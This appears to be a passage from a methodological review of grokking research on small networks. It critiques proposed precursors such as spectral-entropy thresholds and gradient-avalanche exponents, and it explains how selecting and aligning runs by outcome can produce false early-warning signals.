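Their measurement describes how evenly a network spreads its internal activity. They feed 512 training examples into the network and record the list of $d$ numbers that the last layer before the output produces for each one. They then compute the covariance matrix of these lists. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ give the amount of variation in each of $d$ directions, and $p_k=\lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$ is the share in direction $k$. The normalised spectral entropy is

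$$\tilde H=-\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_k\log p_k}{\log d}$$

It is 1 if the variation is equal in all directions and 0 if it is all in one.

In one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 when the models grokked. Truong and colleagues took 0.609 as a critical threshold, below which grokking "invariably follows".

They then trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (a plain network without attention) on the same task modulo 41. Both memorised the training set within 500 steps, and the transformer grokked at about step 1,600. The perceptron's entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The comparison is slightly inexact because the threshold came from a different modulus. But the thresholds that Truong and colleagues report for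 other tasks lie between 0.589 and 0.655, so the change of modulus is unlikely to explain an entropy as low as 0.15.

Because of this result, they describe entropy collapse as necessary but not sufficient for grokking and do not claim that the threshold holds across architectures. They regard the threshold as validated only for one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic.

Truong and colleagues suggest that the perceptron failed because it lacked attention, which helps a network find the frequencies that solve the task. The perceptron's activity did stay almost uncorrelated with those frequencies (at most 0.052). But modular addition doesn't require attention. The two-layer networks in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* had no attention and grokked with both activation functions, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains in detail how two-layer networks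 learn the task. Truong and colleagues' perceptron may have had unsuitable settings or needed more than 80,000 steps.

If the failed run would have grokked with more training, it doesn't show that entropy collapse is insufficient for grokking. It still shows that the threshold can't be used to forecast grokking in a new architecture, because the formula that Truong and colleagues fitted to their transformers predicts almost no remaining delay once the entropy reaches the threshold.

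The claim that the collapse is necessary for grokking also has problems, though the perceptron has no bearing on it. The threshold of 0.609 is an average over ten networks, whose entropies ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 when they grokked, so at least one grokked while its entropy was still above the threshold. So did three of the five networks in a replication. Truong and colleagues also trained ten networks while blending a tenth of one example's internal representation into another's throughout training. They report that this kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, but all ten networks still grokked, on average 5,020 steps later than usual. These results are compatible with a general link between falling entropy and grokking, but not with a threshold that every network must cross to grok.

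One version of the blending experiment also controlled the size of the weights. Of its 30 networks, 28 grokked and two, trained with the same settings, did not cross the threshold in 50,000 steps. These failures fit the original claim better than the perceptron does, but there are only two, and both might have grokked with more training.

### Random labels

Random labels come closest to guaranteeing failure, but they have to be truly random. Opus and Lu first planned to scramble the answers to their addition task with a fixed permutation, so that, for example, every pair summing to 5 would get the label 80. They realised that a network could still learn this by adding the numbers and looking up the result in a list of 113 entries, so the control might have grokked. Instead, they drew a separate random label for each pair of numbers and used the same labels for all 16 networks.

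Opus and Lu used these runs as controls in a study of whether the similarities between independently trained networks change when the networks grok. They matched the hidden units of each pair of networks and measured the overlap between their weights. Among the 16 networks trained on 40% of the table, the standard deviation of the overlaps rose from 0.0044 before grokking to 0.0247 after, a factor of about 5.6. But the networks had also trained for longer by then, and further training with weight decay might spread the overlaps even without generalisation.

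The random-label runs could have tested this. Opus and Lu planned to measure overlaps in these runs at the same epochs as in runs on real addition, but never did, and they write that doing so would now require retraining. The control therefore shows only that networks trained on random labels don't generalise. Their average test accuracy was 0.90%, compared with 0.885% for guessing. The control was also a poor match for the main analysis, because the random-label runs used the same split as the 30% group, while the overlap results come from the 40% group.

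A more basic problem was that the code for matching up hidden units rearranged the weights but not the biases (the constants that a network adds at each layer), so it changed what the network computed. Opus and Lu had tested the code by scrambling a network and confirming that the code could restore it, but they scrambled it with the same faulty function, so the error cancelled out. They now regard the overlap measurements as invalid for their original question.

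Even measuring both groups at the same epochs would not have made them fully comparable. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in a two-layer network learning modular addition, the loss initially falls faster with randomly corrupted labels than with clean ones. Networks with random and real labels may therefore be at different stages of memorisation at the same epoch. A precursor that is sensitive to memorisation could then differ between them long before generalisation begins. Comparing the groups at equal training loss as well as at equal epochs would help to separate the effects of memorisation from those of generalisation.

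### Null baselines are not failed runs

Researchers also compare grokked runs with null baselines such as untrained networks, random walks and pure noise. These show what values a measurement takes when no learning has happened, and so whether a result needs an explanation. They can't show that the result is specific to grokking, because an untrained network hasn't memorised anything, so the difference could come from memorisation.

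Xu compares grokked runs with both a random walk and runs without weight decay. In the grokked runs, a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation in the attention weights over training. This was 5–20 standard deviations more than in a random walk, so the concentration was real. But the concentration was also moderately high in runs without weight decay, so comparison with a random walk alone would have made it look more distinctive of grokking than it was.

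The choice of null baseline can also affect whether a network looks organised. Sivasankar's study of 180 networks measures how many hidden units have organised around the same pattern. For each unit, Sivasankar averages the activation over all inputs with the same answer, splits the averages into frequencies or their equivalent for the task, and finds the strongest one. The score is the share of units that agree on the most common pattern, adjusted for chance. On one task, composing permutations of five objects, the 95th percentile of scores was 0.08 for random noise and 0.40 for untrained networks. A baseline of pure noise would therefore have made an untrained network look organised, perhaps because the averaging itself creates some apparent structure before training begins.

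The first version of Sivasankar's paper had a worse null. It described the score as permutation-tested, which normally means shuffling the labels many times to see how high the score gets by chance. But every shuffle gave essentially the same score, with a standard deviation of at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of rounding error. With so little spread, even a trivial excess over the null looks overwhelmingly significant. Sivasankar replaced the shuffles with 200 untrained networks for each task.

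The revised version withdraws most of the original claims, including the causal and predictive ones mentioned earlier:

- **Cause.** The first version called this organisation a causal precursor of grokking. Its only intervention changed the weight decay after the units had organised and never changed the organisation itself.
- **Prediction.** The first version called the score the earliest available predictor. Memorisation comes earlier, and the time at which units organised was only weakly related to the grokking time (a rank correlation of 0.18).
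- **Addition only.** The first version concluded that the early signal was specific to addition, because it appeared late in multiplication. For multiplication, however, Sivasankar had averaged the activations over x + y, which isn't the answer to that task.

The revision omits several other analyses, including a proposed law relating weight decay to timing. A reader had found inconsistent numbers in some of them, and Sivasankar no longer relies on any.

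The finding that still holds is about how to read a network. In multiplication modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If we list the answers in that order, multiplying by 3 moves each one place along. This ordering turns multiplication into addition, so a network's solution should appear as simple frequencies. Sivasankar trained 60 networks on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, and scored the same activations with the answers ordered by powers, in numerical order and in random orders. In all 60 networks, the score reached 0.50 first when the answers were ordered by powers. This was true of 59 networks when the score also had to stay there for 500 steps.

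A fixed threshold favours the multiplicative order, because untrained networks already score higher in it. When Sivasankar required the same rise above each order's untrained level, the multiplicative order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every modulus. Memorisation can't explain this, because all the scores come from the same network at the same moment.

The results were less consistent on six other tasks, each based on a different finite group. The reading suited to the group beat random orders at every required rise on four tasks and in 7 of 10 tests on a fifth. On the sixth, which used the group of rotations and reflections of a 16-sided polygon, it had no significant advantage once the required rise was equal.

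These experiments also showed that two controls were flawed. The first used the order in which the dataset listed the elements as a wrong order, but on five of the six groups it was close to a correct one. The second, in Sivasankar's unpublished drafts, used a threshold of 0.80, while the main score used 0.50. For one group, the random-order control crossed the threshold before grokking in 1 of 20 runs at 0.80 and in 19 of 20 at 0.50. Sivasankar had taken the low count as evidence that random orders removed the signal.

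The revision has much better null baselines than the original, but only one of its 180 networks failed to grok. The revision therefore can't show how often hidden units organise this way in networks that never generalise.

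## How selecting and aligning runs by outcome can create a false precursor

A study with many failed runs can still report a false precursor. If researchers sort runs by outcome and then compare earlier measurements, the two groups can differ on average long before the runs end, even though every run followed the same rules and could still have either generalised or failed at that point.

### A fair random walk, sorted by how it ends

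A random walk starts at 0, moves up or down by one with each toss of a fair coin, and stops at +10 or −10. From position $x$, the chance of ending at +10 is $(x+10)/20$, which is 50% at the start and 75% at +5.

Now keep only the walks that ended at +10. Among these, the chance that a walk at $x$ stepped up is

$$P(\text{up}\mid x,\ \text{ends at }+10)=\frac12\cdot\frac{(x+11)/20}{(x+10)/20}=\frac{x+11}{2(x+10)}$$

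In the selected walks, the probability of a step up is 0.55 at $x=0$ and 0.6 at $x=-5$. At $x=-9$ it is 1, because a step down would have ended the walk at −10. The selected walks look as if something were pushing them upwards, most strongly when they were closest to failing. But every toss was fair, and the apparent push comes from discarding the walks that ended at −10.

The group averages therefore separate from the first step. For the first ten steps, the average position after $n$ steps is exactly $n/10$ among walks that end at +10 and $-n/10$ among the rest. By step 10 the averages are +1 and −1, although the average walk lasts 100 steps. With enough walks, this difference would be statistically significant by any test, and a plot of the two averages would seem to show a warning sign about 90 steps before the average walk ends.

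A single walk's current position helps predict its outcome, since a walk at +2 has a 60% chance of ending at +10. Its recent trend adds no further information, because a walk at 0 has even odds whether it has just climbed from −4 or just fallen from +4. Comparing successful walks with failed ones doesn't expose the mistake of treating the trend as a precursor. Selecting by outcome gives the failed walks an equally strong downward trend, so the false difference between the two groups is twice the trend in the successful walks alone.

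### Populations that collapse by chance

Ecologists ran into this problem when looking for warning signs of sudden collapse in lakes, fisheries and past climates, because they mostly tested those signs on records of systems that had already collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated the records that would result if the collapses happened purely by chance.

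Their simulated population has random births and deaths, and the rates depend only on its current size $n$. In the code that Boettiger (2013), in *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations*, posted for a follow-up, the rates are

$$b(n)=\frac{eKn^2}{n^2+h^2},\qquad d(n)=en+a$$

with $e=0.5$, $K=1000$, $h=200$ and $a=180$. Births and deaths then balance at about 500 animals and again at about 250. Above 250 the population tends to return to 500, and below 250 it tends to die out. The parameters never change, so the population isn't approaching a tipping point, and any collapse is an unlucky run of deaths.

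Boettiger and Hastings took the 266 simulations that collapsed and extracted the stretch just before each collapse, while the population was still above the critical size. They calculated two standard warning signals, variance and autocorrelation, in a window that moved along this stretch. Autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles the one before it. Both signals should rise as a system nears a real tipping point, because the system recovers more slowly from disturbances.

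To decide whether a signal was rising, they used Kendall's tau. Take every pair of time points and count the pairs in which the later value is higher ($C$) and those in which it is lower ($D$). With $m$ time points and no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\tfrac12 m(m-1)}$$

Tau is 1 if the signal always rises, −1 if it always falls and around 0 if it has no trend. In a random sample of all the simulations, tau took both positive and negative values. In the simulations that collapsed, tau shifted towards positive values for both variance and autocorrelation, and many of these values would normally count as evidence of an approaching tipping point. A second model, with a different growth rule and two surviving population sizes, had a similar bias.

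The bias arises because a population that normally recovers can only cross the critical size through a quick series of losses. During that series, each value is close to the last and far from the usual level, which raises both signals at the end of the record. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system nearing a tipping point, and it gave no false positives in the 266 collapses. They warn that this result doesn't make such models immune to the bias.

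The paper first gives the number of simulations as 20,000, but later says that 266 of "the 1,000 replicates" collapsed. The total was probably 20,000, because the paper also says that such a transition occurs in only 1% of simulations, and 266 is 1.3% of 20,000 but 27% of 1,000. The smaller number may have come from Boettiger's follow-up code, which runs 20 batches of 1,000. The comparison between the collapsed group and an unselected sample holds with either total.

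How often the researcher records the system matters more. In *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, an earlier attempt with 1,000 simulations, of which 129 collapsed, Boettiger (2012) found no difference between the groups because the final plunge happened between two observations. In the later *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger (2012) recorded the population more often and the false signal appeared, most strongly in the variance. Similarly, a grokking study might find nothing with a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, but with one every 50 steps it might find a "precursor" that is only the beginning of the jump.

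The ecologist John Drake replied that the bias might be useful, because if variance rises before collapses caused by chance, it could help forecast them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested this on a process with only one stable state, in which collapse is impossible. They selected the simulations that strayed about 3.6 standard deviations from that state and found the same rise in variance and autocorrelation. The pattern accompanies any large excursion, including those that end in a return to normal.

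Their theoretical argument also limits how early a warning could come. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $L$ the distance to be covered, the wait for a chance excursion grows as $\exp(L^2/\sigma^2)$, but the excursion's duration grows only as $\log(L/\sigma)$. Going from $L=2\sigma$ to $L=4\sigma$ multiplies the wait by about 160,000 but only doubles the duration. Any signal in the excursion is therefore very short compared with the wait before it.

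### When a complete set of runs helps

Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments in which researchers observe every system, not just those that collapsed. This is hard with lakes but easy with small neural networks. A researcher can fix the settings, choose the seeds in advance, log every run to the end of the training budget and analyse them all.

Having the complete set of runs isn't enough, however. Boettiger and Hastings also had all their simulations, and the false signal appeared when they selected the 266. An analyst has to define the alarm, apply it to every run, and calculate what fraction of the runs that set it off went on to grok. That fraction estimates $P(G\mid S)$, whereas averaging the signal over the grokked runs reflects $P(S\mid G)$. Confusing the two is the prosecutor's fallacy of the paper's title, named after trials in which prosecutors argued that a person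 who matched the evidence must be guilty because few innocent people would match it.

Screening runs by their accuracy curves, as Lin and Wang did, undoes the benefit of replicates because it removes runs based on what happened in them. Abandoning runs that look hopeless or replacing a failed seed with another has the same effect.

### Steady drift or chance escape

Researchers have proposed both that grokking results from a rare chance event, like the change in the simulated population, and that the network moves steadily towards generalising. How well these examples apply to grokking depends on which account is correct.

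Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, argue for steady drift. After a network memorises its training set, weight decay shrinks its weights at a roughly constant percentage rate, and the network generalises once they are small enough. Let $V$ be the sum of the squared weights, $V_{\text{mem}}$ its value at memorisation and $V_\star$ the value at which the network groks. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the delay is

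$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}\approx\frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

The constant $\kappa$ corrects for the optimiser and is about 0.24 for their one-layer transformers. If $\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=1$ and $V$ has to fall tenfold, the delay is about 4,800 steps. Halving the learning rate doubles the delay.

Truong and colleagues set the constants using one group of runs and predicted the delays in 26 others with an average error of 17.7%. This is a good result, because the delays varied 41-fold and runs with identical settings differ by about 20%. When they also froze the size of the weights or removed weight decay at memorisation, none of six networks grokked, while all three left alone did. These interventions show that shrinking the weights matters in this setting, but not that it is sufficient. Truong and colleagues think the weights must also turn about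 47 degrees from their direction at memorisation, and in the frozen runs they turned only about 12.

Selection affects this evidence too. The prediction error for the delay can be computed only for runs that grokked, so the 17.7% doesn't measure how often the formula would predict grokking in a network that never groks. The paper also supports the constant rate of shrinking with a median fit of $R^2=0.97$ over 39 one-layer runs, but it included only fits above 0.9.

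Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue for chance escape. In their account, a network gets stuck in a state where it has learned only some features of the task, and a barrier of higher loss separates it from a better one. The random choice of examples in each batch jostles the weights until, by luck, they cross. The average escape time $\tau$ follows the law that chemists use for reactions that need a burst of heat:

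$$\ln\tau=\ln\tau_0+\frac{\Delta E}{T},\qquad T\propto\frac{\eta}{B}$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the effective barrier height, $B$ is the batch size, and $T$ is the noise strength, which acts as a temperature.

They tested this on a linear network with 170 parameters, learning a task with two features. From a random start, it learned both in about 10 epochs. To create a trap, they trained a network under regularisation (a penalty on large weights) so strong that it could keep only one feature, then weakened the penalty. This network stayed stuck for about 5,500 epochs before it abruptly learned the second feature. One that started with neither feature took more than 10,000. When they varied the learning rate, the escape times fitted the law closely ($R^2=0.991$).

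This shows that chance escape can produce a long delay and a sudden jump, but not that it does so in ordinary grokking. The networks that got stuck had been put in that state on purpose, and the one that started at random never got stuck. The network also couldn't memorise its training set, whereas grokking usually means memorising first and generalising later. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

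Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the delay under drift, but under chance escape it doubles the exponent $\Delta E/T$, so the delay grows about 55-fold if that exponent was 4. Truong and colleagues found that the delay varied as $\eta^{-1.02}$, almost exactly as expected under drift.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) gives further evidence for drift. Kataria trained 384 configurations of a network without attention on modular addition and division, using the whole training set at every step. This removes the batch noise that drives escape in Ersoy and Wiesner's account, yet 297 of the 356 completed runs grokked.

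The spread of grokking times also helps show whether a network's chance of escaping changes as it waits. If a network has the same small chance of escaping at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting time equals its mean. Kataria reran ten configurations with five seeds each and found a typical standard deviation of 8% of the mean, rising to 18% close to the settings where networks stop grokking. The training had no batch noise, so these reruns can't show how much the times would vary with it. Kataria also fitted a curve to all the runs and found that the chance of grokking rises with time (a Weibull shape of 1.4, where 1 would mean a constant chance). The fit is weaker evidence against a constant chance than the reruns are. A shape of 1.4 implies a standard deviation of about 72% of the mean, far more than the reruns had, and most of that spread probably reflects differences between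 configurations that the fit didn't account for.

Opus and Lu's runs on 30% of the addition table also suggest that the chance of success per epoch was not constant. If it had been, we would expect about nine of the 11 successful runs to have passed 50% test accuracy before epoch 28,861, but the first did so at that epoch.

Escape by pure chance therefore looks unlikely for the standard arithmetic tasks. Chance can still decide some outcomes, as in Ootani's thread experiment. A network might also drift for thousands of steps to a point where a small disturbance can trigger escape.

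If drift dominates, a measurement of how far a network has moved could signal grokking long before it happens. The same measurement should also rise in runs that failed only because they were slow. If chance escape dominates, a network that will grok in 10,000 steps is no different from one that will still be stuck after 100,000. Until the escape begins, researchers could estimate what share of runs will grok in a given time, but not which ones. Any earlier difference between the groups would have the same cause as the gap between the two sets of random walks.

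### Lining runs up on the grokking time

Runs grok at different steps, so averaging them step by step blurs whatever happens around grokking. Researchers often shift each run so that its grokking step becomes zero, as Wang's gradient study does, and then average. The curves become much clearer, but the horizontal axis now depends on the grokking step, which is unknown until the run has grokked, so an alarm can't be set for "500 steps before grokking".

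Alignment also adds a trend. If we line up the successful random walks on the step at which they first reached +10, the last two steps are always upward. Each walk must reach 10 from 9, and it must have reached 9 from 8, because it would have stopped if it had already been at 10. The step before those is upward three times in four. The average therefore rises steeply just before the walks reach +10, although none of them had a tendency to climb. A quantity that moves closely with test accuracy will show a similar rise if grokking time is defined as the first time accuracy crosses a threshold.

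Failed runs have no grokking time to align on. The comparison simulations in Boettiger's follow-up code had no event to align on either, so the code used the opening stretch of each. This does little harm when a population starts at its usual size and the parameters stay constant, because its early and late fluctuations are similar. In a neural network, however, the training loss, the gradients and the size of the weights all change during training. Comparing grokked runs just before their jump with failed runs at the end of the training budget may therefore mostly measure differences in how long the runs have trained.

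Even among grokked runs, the grokking time can fall at different stages of internal development. Truong (2026) shows this in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* using effective rank, which indicates how many directions a weight matrix uses. Effective rank is $e^H$, where $H$ is the spectral entropy defined earlier, computed from the matrix's squared singular values without dividing by $\log d$.

Truong trained networks without attention on addition modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the overall size of the weights at a fixed multiple of the size at which an unconstrained network groks. At grokking time, the effective rank of the matrix that encodes the input numbers was similar for multiples of 1.00 and 1.05 (about 46 and about 48). After long training, it had fallen only to about 42 at 1.00 but to about 12 at 1.05.

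The setting that didn't compress still grokked. Its test accuracy levelled off near 99%, well above the 90% that Truong requires, though short of the 100% that the others reached. A measurement taken at grokking time can therefore miss a large difference between two networks that both generalised.

In the networks that did compress, the rank settled about 18,000 steps after grokking, roughly the same number of steps as grokking had taken. Measuring the rank at grokking overestimates the final rank by a factor of three to five. Waiting longer doesn't always fix this, because in a related experiment with weak weight decay, the rank settled at about 22 after grokking and then fell again to about 4.

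The timing also depends on architecture. Truong found that 87% of the total compression had happened by the grokking time in a plain transformer, and 25% in the same transformer with layer normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal activity. Truong regards these figures as rough because they come from few seeds. Still, if we aligned both sets of runs on grokking time, falling rank would look like a precursor in the plain transformer and a consequence in the one with layer normalisation.

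### Comparing runs of the same age

Medical researchers have a similar problem, called immortal time bias. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* (Weymann, Krebs and Regier, 2024) describes it as arising when treated patients must remain free of the outcome for some period but the comparison group need not. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival*, a study of a cancer drug, provides a simple example. Patients whose tumours respond must have lived long enough to respond, while patients who die in the first week count as non-responders. Responders would therefore live longer on average even if responding did them no good.

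Likewise, an early alarm can go off only in a run that hasn't grokked yet, and the longer the run goes without grokking, the more chances the alarm has to go off. Suppose an alarm is pure noise and has a 5% chance of going off in every 1,000 steps. It will go off at least once in about 40% of runs that grok at step 10,000 and in more than 99% of failed runs that train for 100,000 steps. A researcher who checks only whether the alarm ever went off would conclude that it predicts failure.

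Comparing runs at the same step, and including only those that have not yet grokked, avoids this false precursor. The invented example below has five runs with the same settings, each trained for up to 40,000 steps. The measured quantity rises by about one unit per 1,000 steps in every run, and by about two extra units shortly before grokking.

| Run | Groks at step | Value at 8,000 | Value at 14,000 | Value at 20,000 | Value at 38,000 |
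|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10 | – | – | – |
| B | 16,000 | 8 | 16 | – | – |
| C | 22,000 | 9 | 13 | 22 | – |
| D | not by 40,000 | 8 | 15 | 19 | 37 |
| E | not by 40,000 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 39 |

An aligned comparison measures each grokked run 2,000 steps before it groks, which gives 10, 16 and 22, an average of 16. Measuring the failed runs 2,000 steps before their budget ends gives 37 and 39, an average of 38. The failed runs have higher values because they are measured later in training. The comparison therefore makes the quantity look far lower in runs that are about to grok, which is wrong even about the direction of the effect.

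In a landmark analysis, we choose one step in advance, exclude every run that has already grokked by then, group the rest by the signal at that step and follow them forwards. A landmark at step 14,000 excludes run A. If a signal of 15 or more counts as an alarm, the alarm is on in B and D and off in C and E. One run in each pair groks by step 40,000, so the alarm does not help predict whether a run will grok by then. Within 5,000 steps of the landmark, however, one of the two runs with the alarm on groks and neither of the others does. Anyone reporting a landmark analysis therefore has to state how far ahead they are trying to predict.

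The method is easy to apply and uses only what someone watching a run could know, but it discards information. *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* points out that it ignores events before the landmark and that its results hold only for those who reach it. In the example, the results do not apply to fast runs like A. Weymann and colleagues warn that results can also change a good deal with the choice of landmark, so it makes sense to report several, as the avelumab study did with weeks 7 and 13.

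Risk-set matching uses more of the data. Each time a run groks, we compare it with all the runs that have not yet grokked, measuring every run at the same earlier step. At step 8,000, run A had a value of 10 and the other four averaged 8. At step 14,000, run B had 16 and the remaining three averaged 14. At step 20,000, run C had 22 and the remaining two averaged 20. Each time, the run about to grok was two units above the average of the others, which is the real effect that the aligned comparison hid.

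Run C serves as a comparison for A and B until it groks. Using only D and E, the runs that fail to grok, would again select runs by what happened to them later, because someone watching at step 8,000 couldn't have known that C would grok and D would not.

Weymann and colleagues describe a related method that gives each patient without a date a random one drawn from the treated group's dates. A failed run could similarly receive a random date from the runs that grokked under the same settings. However, random dates don't account for differences between patients, and Weymann and colleagues cite simulations in which the method removed only part of the bias.

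Matching on age doesn't control for position. At any given step, a random walk that is about to reach +10 will be higher than most of the others, so risk-set matching would find a real difference between them. To find out whether an upward trend helps predict which walks will reach +10, we would also have to compare walks at the same position. For neural networks, that means also matching runs on current test accuracy and test loss. If a signal no longer separates the runs after this matching, it only reflects how well the network already performs.

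## The gradient-avalanche study and its ungrokked runs

Matching is harder when the signal belongs to a whole group of runs, as with the gradient measurement Wang proposes, an exponent fitted across networks of different sizes. Wang reports that the exponent differs between grokked and failed runs 100–200 epochs before test accuracy rises, and concludes that it could classify runs in advance. The method borrows from a model of earthquakes in which a slipping piece of a fault passes part of its load to its neighbours and may make them slip too.

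### From gradients to an exponent

A network with $N$ parameters has $N$ gradients, which show how strongly, and in which direction, each parameter affects the training error. For each batch, the probe works in four steps:

1. It assigns every parameter to a node on a fixed random graph. Nodes have about four links on average, and a few have many more. The links have nothing to do with how the network is wired.
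2. It sets a threshold at the 90th percentile of the gradients' sizes, ignoring their signs. The largest tenth of the gradients are therefore active at the start.
3. Each active node gives up 30% of its gradient and divides that amount equally among its neighbours.
4. It checks all the nodes against the threshold again and repeats the third step until no node is active, or for at most 20 rounds.

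If node $i$ is active and has $k_i$ neighbours, the redistribution rule is

$$g_i'=(1-\alpha)\,g_i,\qquad g_j'=g_j+\frac{\alpha\,g_i}{k_i}\ \text{ for each neighbour } j,\qquad \alpha=0.3$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a node with four neighbours has a gradient of 1. The node keeps 0.7 and gives each neighbour 0.075. A neighbour at 0.45 rises to 0.525 and becomes active in the next round, while a neighbour at −0.45 moves to −0.375 and stays inactive. The first node is still above the threshold, so it will be active again. The avalanche size $s$ is the number of active nodes, summed over all rounds.

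For each epoch, Wang takes the largest avalanche from any batch, $s_{\max}$, and fits a straight line across networks of different widths:

$$\log s_{\max}=D\log N+c$$

The exponent $D$ is 1 if avalanches are ten times as large in a network with ten times as many parameters. Wang calls $D$ an effective dimension and describes networks with $D>1$ as supercritical and those with $D<1$ as subcritical. The boundary comes from a control in which Wang ran the probe on artificial gradients drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. These gave a $D$ of about 1 regardless of the kind of graph the probe used.

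The threshold largely explains why $D$ is usually near 1. In any network, it makes a tenth of the parameters active at the start, unless many gradients are exactly equal, so an avalanche has at least about $N/10$ updates. The number of updates per parameter, $s/N$, can still vary, and $D-1$ describes how it changes with network size. Wang and Du make this explicit in a follow-up study, *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026). They also point out that multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the avalanche unchanged, because the threshold scales with the gradients. This is an advantage over Xu's commutator defect, which can grow just because gradients shrink after memorisation.

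Wang interprets a $D$ other than 1 as a sign of correlations between the gradients of different parameters. But a few very large gradients could have the same effect without any correlation. A gradient 100 times the threshold takes 13 rounds to fall below it even if nothing flows back, because $0.7^{13}$ is just under 0.01. If larger networks have a higher proportion of such gradients, $D$ will exceed 1. The Gaussian control can't distinguish between the two explanations, because its gradients have neither correlations nor extreme values.

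Wang and Du later added a control in which they shuffled the real values among the nodes. This keeps the extreme values but destroys any relation between a parameter's gradient and its place on the graph. They then measured how avalanche duration depends on network size. In one family of language models, Pico-LM, the shuffled data behaved almost like the real data. In another, Pythia, the distribution of values accounted for about three quarters of the difference between the real data and the Gaussian control. These results are for duration rather than size, and for language models rather than modular addition, but they make correlation a less obvious explanation of $D$ in Wang's grokking study, which has no shuffled control.

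### The change in D around grokking

The main experiments use addition modulo 59, with 80% of the 3,481 table entries used for training and 20% for testing. Wang trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads at six widths from 24 to 128, so the networks have between 6,635 and 115,003 parameters.

Networks of different widths grok at very different times, so Wang aligns the runs by relative time, $t=(\text{epoch}-g)/g$, where $g$ is the grokking time. On this scale, the exponent $D$ averaged 1.12 ± 0.02 before grokking and 0.92 ± 0.02 after it. Over the range of sizes studied, an exponent of 1.12 means the largest network had about 41% more updates per parameter than the smallest, while an exponent of 0.92 means it had about 20% fewer.

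Two checks support this change. Wang repeated the experiment with addition modulo 47 and found nearly the same exponent at the grokking time, 0.91 ± 0.03 compared with 0.89 ± 0.03 for modulo 59. The result also doesn't depend on any single width. Leaving out any one of the four middle widths moved $D$ by less than 0.02. Leaving out the smallest or largest moved it by up to 0.08, but the exponents before and after grokking stayed on opposite sides of 1 in every case.

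But the quoted errors are probably too small, because Wang estimated them by resampling pairs of seed and epoch, as though successive snapshots of one run were independent. Resampling whole runs would have better estimated how much $D$ would vary in a new set of networks.

Wang also checked the probe itself. In an earlier version of the method, the redistributed gradients replaced the original ones in the weight update, which on XOR rotated the update by about 31 degrees on average. Wang compared this version with a "shadow probe" that works on a copy of the gradients and doesn't affect training. Around the grokking time, $D$ differed between the two versions by at most 0.14 on addition and 0.11 on XOR. A difference of 0.14 is small compared with the gap Wang reports between grokked and failed runs, but it's larger than the distance between $D$ and 1 on either side of grokking. The comparison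 also requires a grokking time, so it doesn't cover failed runs. Similar values of $D$ don't guarantee that the same seeds grok with and without the probe, since a change in rounding easily flipped outcomes in Ootani's experiments.

The relative clock also compares runs at different epochs. At $t=-0.5$, a run that groks at epoch 3,000 is at epoch 1,500, and one that groks at epoch 100 is at epoch 50. If narrow networks take longer to grok, the fit at any value of $t$ compares narrow networks at later epochs with wide networks at earlier ones. If the number of updates per parameter also falls slowly during training in every network, whether or not it will grok, the narrow networks would have smaller avalanches because they have trained for longer, and $D$ would be above 1. A 41% difference in updates per parameter between the smallest and largest networks would be enough to give $D=1.12$.

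The direction of the change also depends on the task. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026), a companion paper on XOR, reports that $D$ rises from 0.90 to 1.20 when the networks learn the task. Wang argues that $D$ approaches the same critical value from opposite sides on XOR and addition, and that this is unlikely to be an artefact of either task. That is a fair point in favour of the theory, but the opposite movements make $D$ harder to use as a warning. A $D$ of 1.2 would be typical of a network that has succeeded on XOR and of one that hasn't yet succeeded on addition, so an observer would have to know in advance which way $D$ moves on a new task.

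### Who is in the two groups

All of these checks compare grokked runs with themselves at different times. The claim that $D$ distinguishes runs that will grok from runs that won't rests on one comparison between two groups. The XOR paper relies on the same failed runs for its negative controls.

The grokked group contains runs at the six widths of the main experiments. The ungrokked group contains every run with the same numbers of heads and layers that failed within the training budget, at all available widths. The study also used networks of width 16, so the ungrokked group may include networks smaller than any in the grokked group. Wang gives the total number of runs in each group but doesn't break the totals down by width. The breakdown matters more than the total because the signal is a slope across widths.

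At epoch 100, $D$ was about 1.02 in the grokked group and 1.75 in the ungrokked group. The straight-line fits had an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 in both groups. In the ungrokked group, $D$ stayed above 1 throughout training.

To see how the mix of widths can affect such a gap, suppose that $s=N/2$ in every network. Networks with 10,000 and 100,000 parameters then have avalanches of 5,000 and 50,000 updates, and $D$ is exactly 1. Now suppose that the larger networks have entered a phase of training in which avalanches are twice as large, while the smaller ones have not. The avalanches become 5,000 and 100,000, and

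$$D=\frac{\log(100{,}000/5{,}000)}{\log(100{,}000/10{,}000)}=\frac{\log 20}{\log 10}\approx1.30$$

Avalanche size is still proportional to $N$ within each phase. The exponent has risen to 1.30 only because the different values of $N$ are at different phases. If avalanches were instead half as large in the later phase, the exponent would be 0.70.

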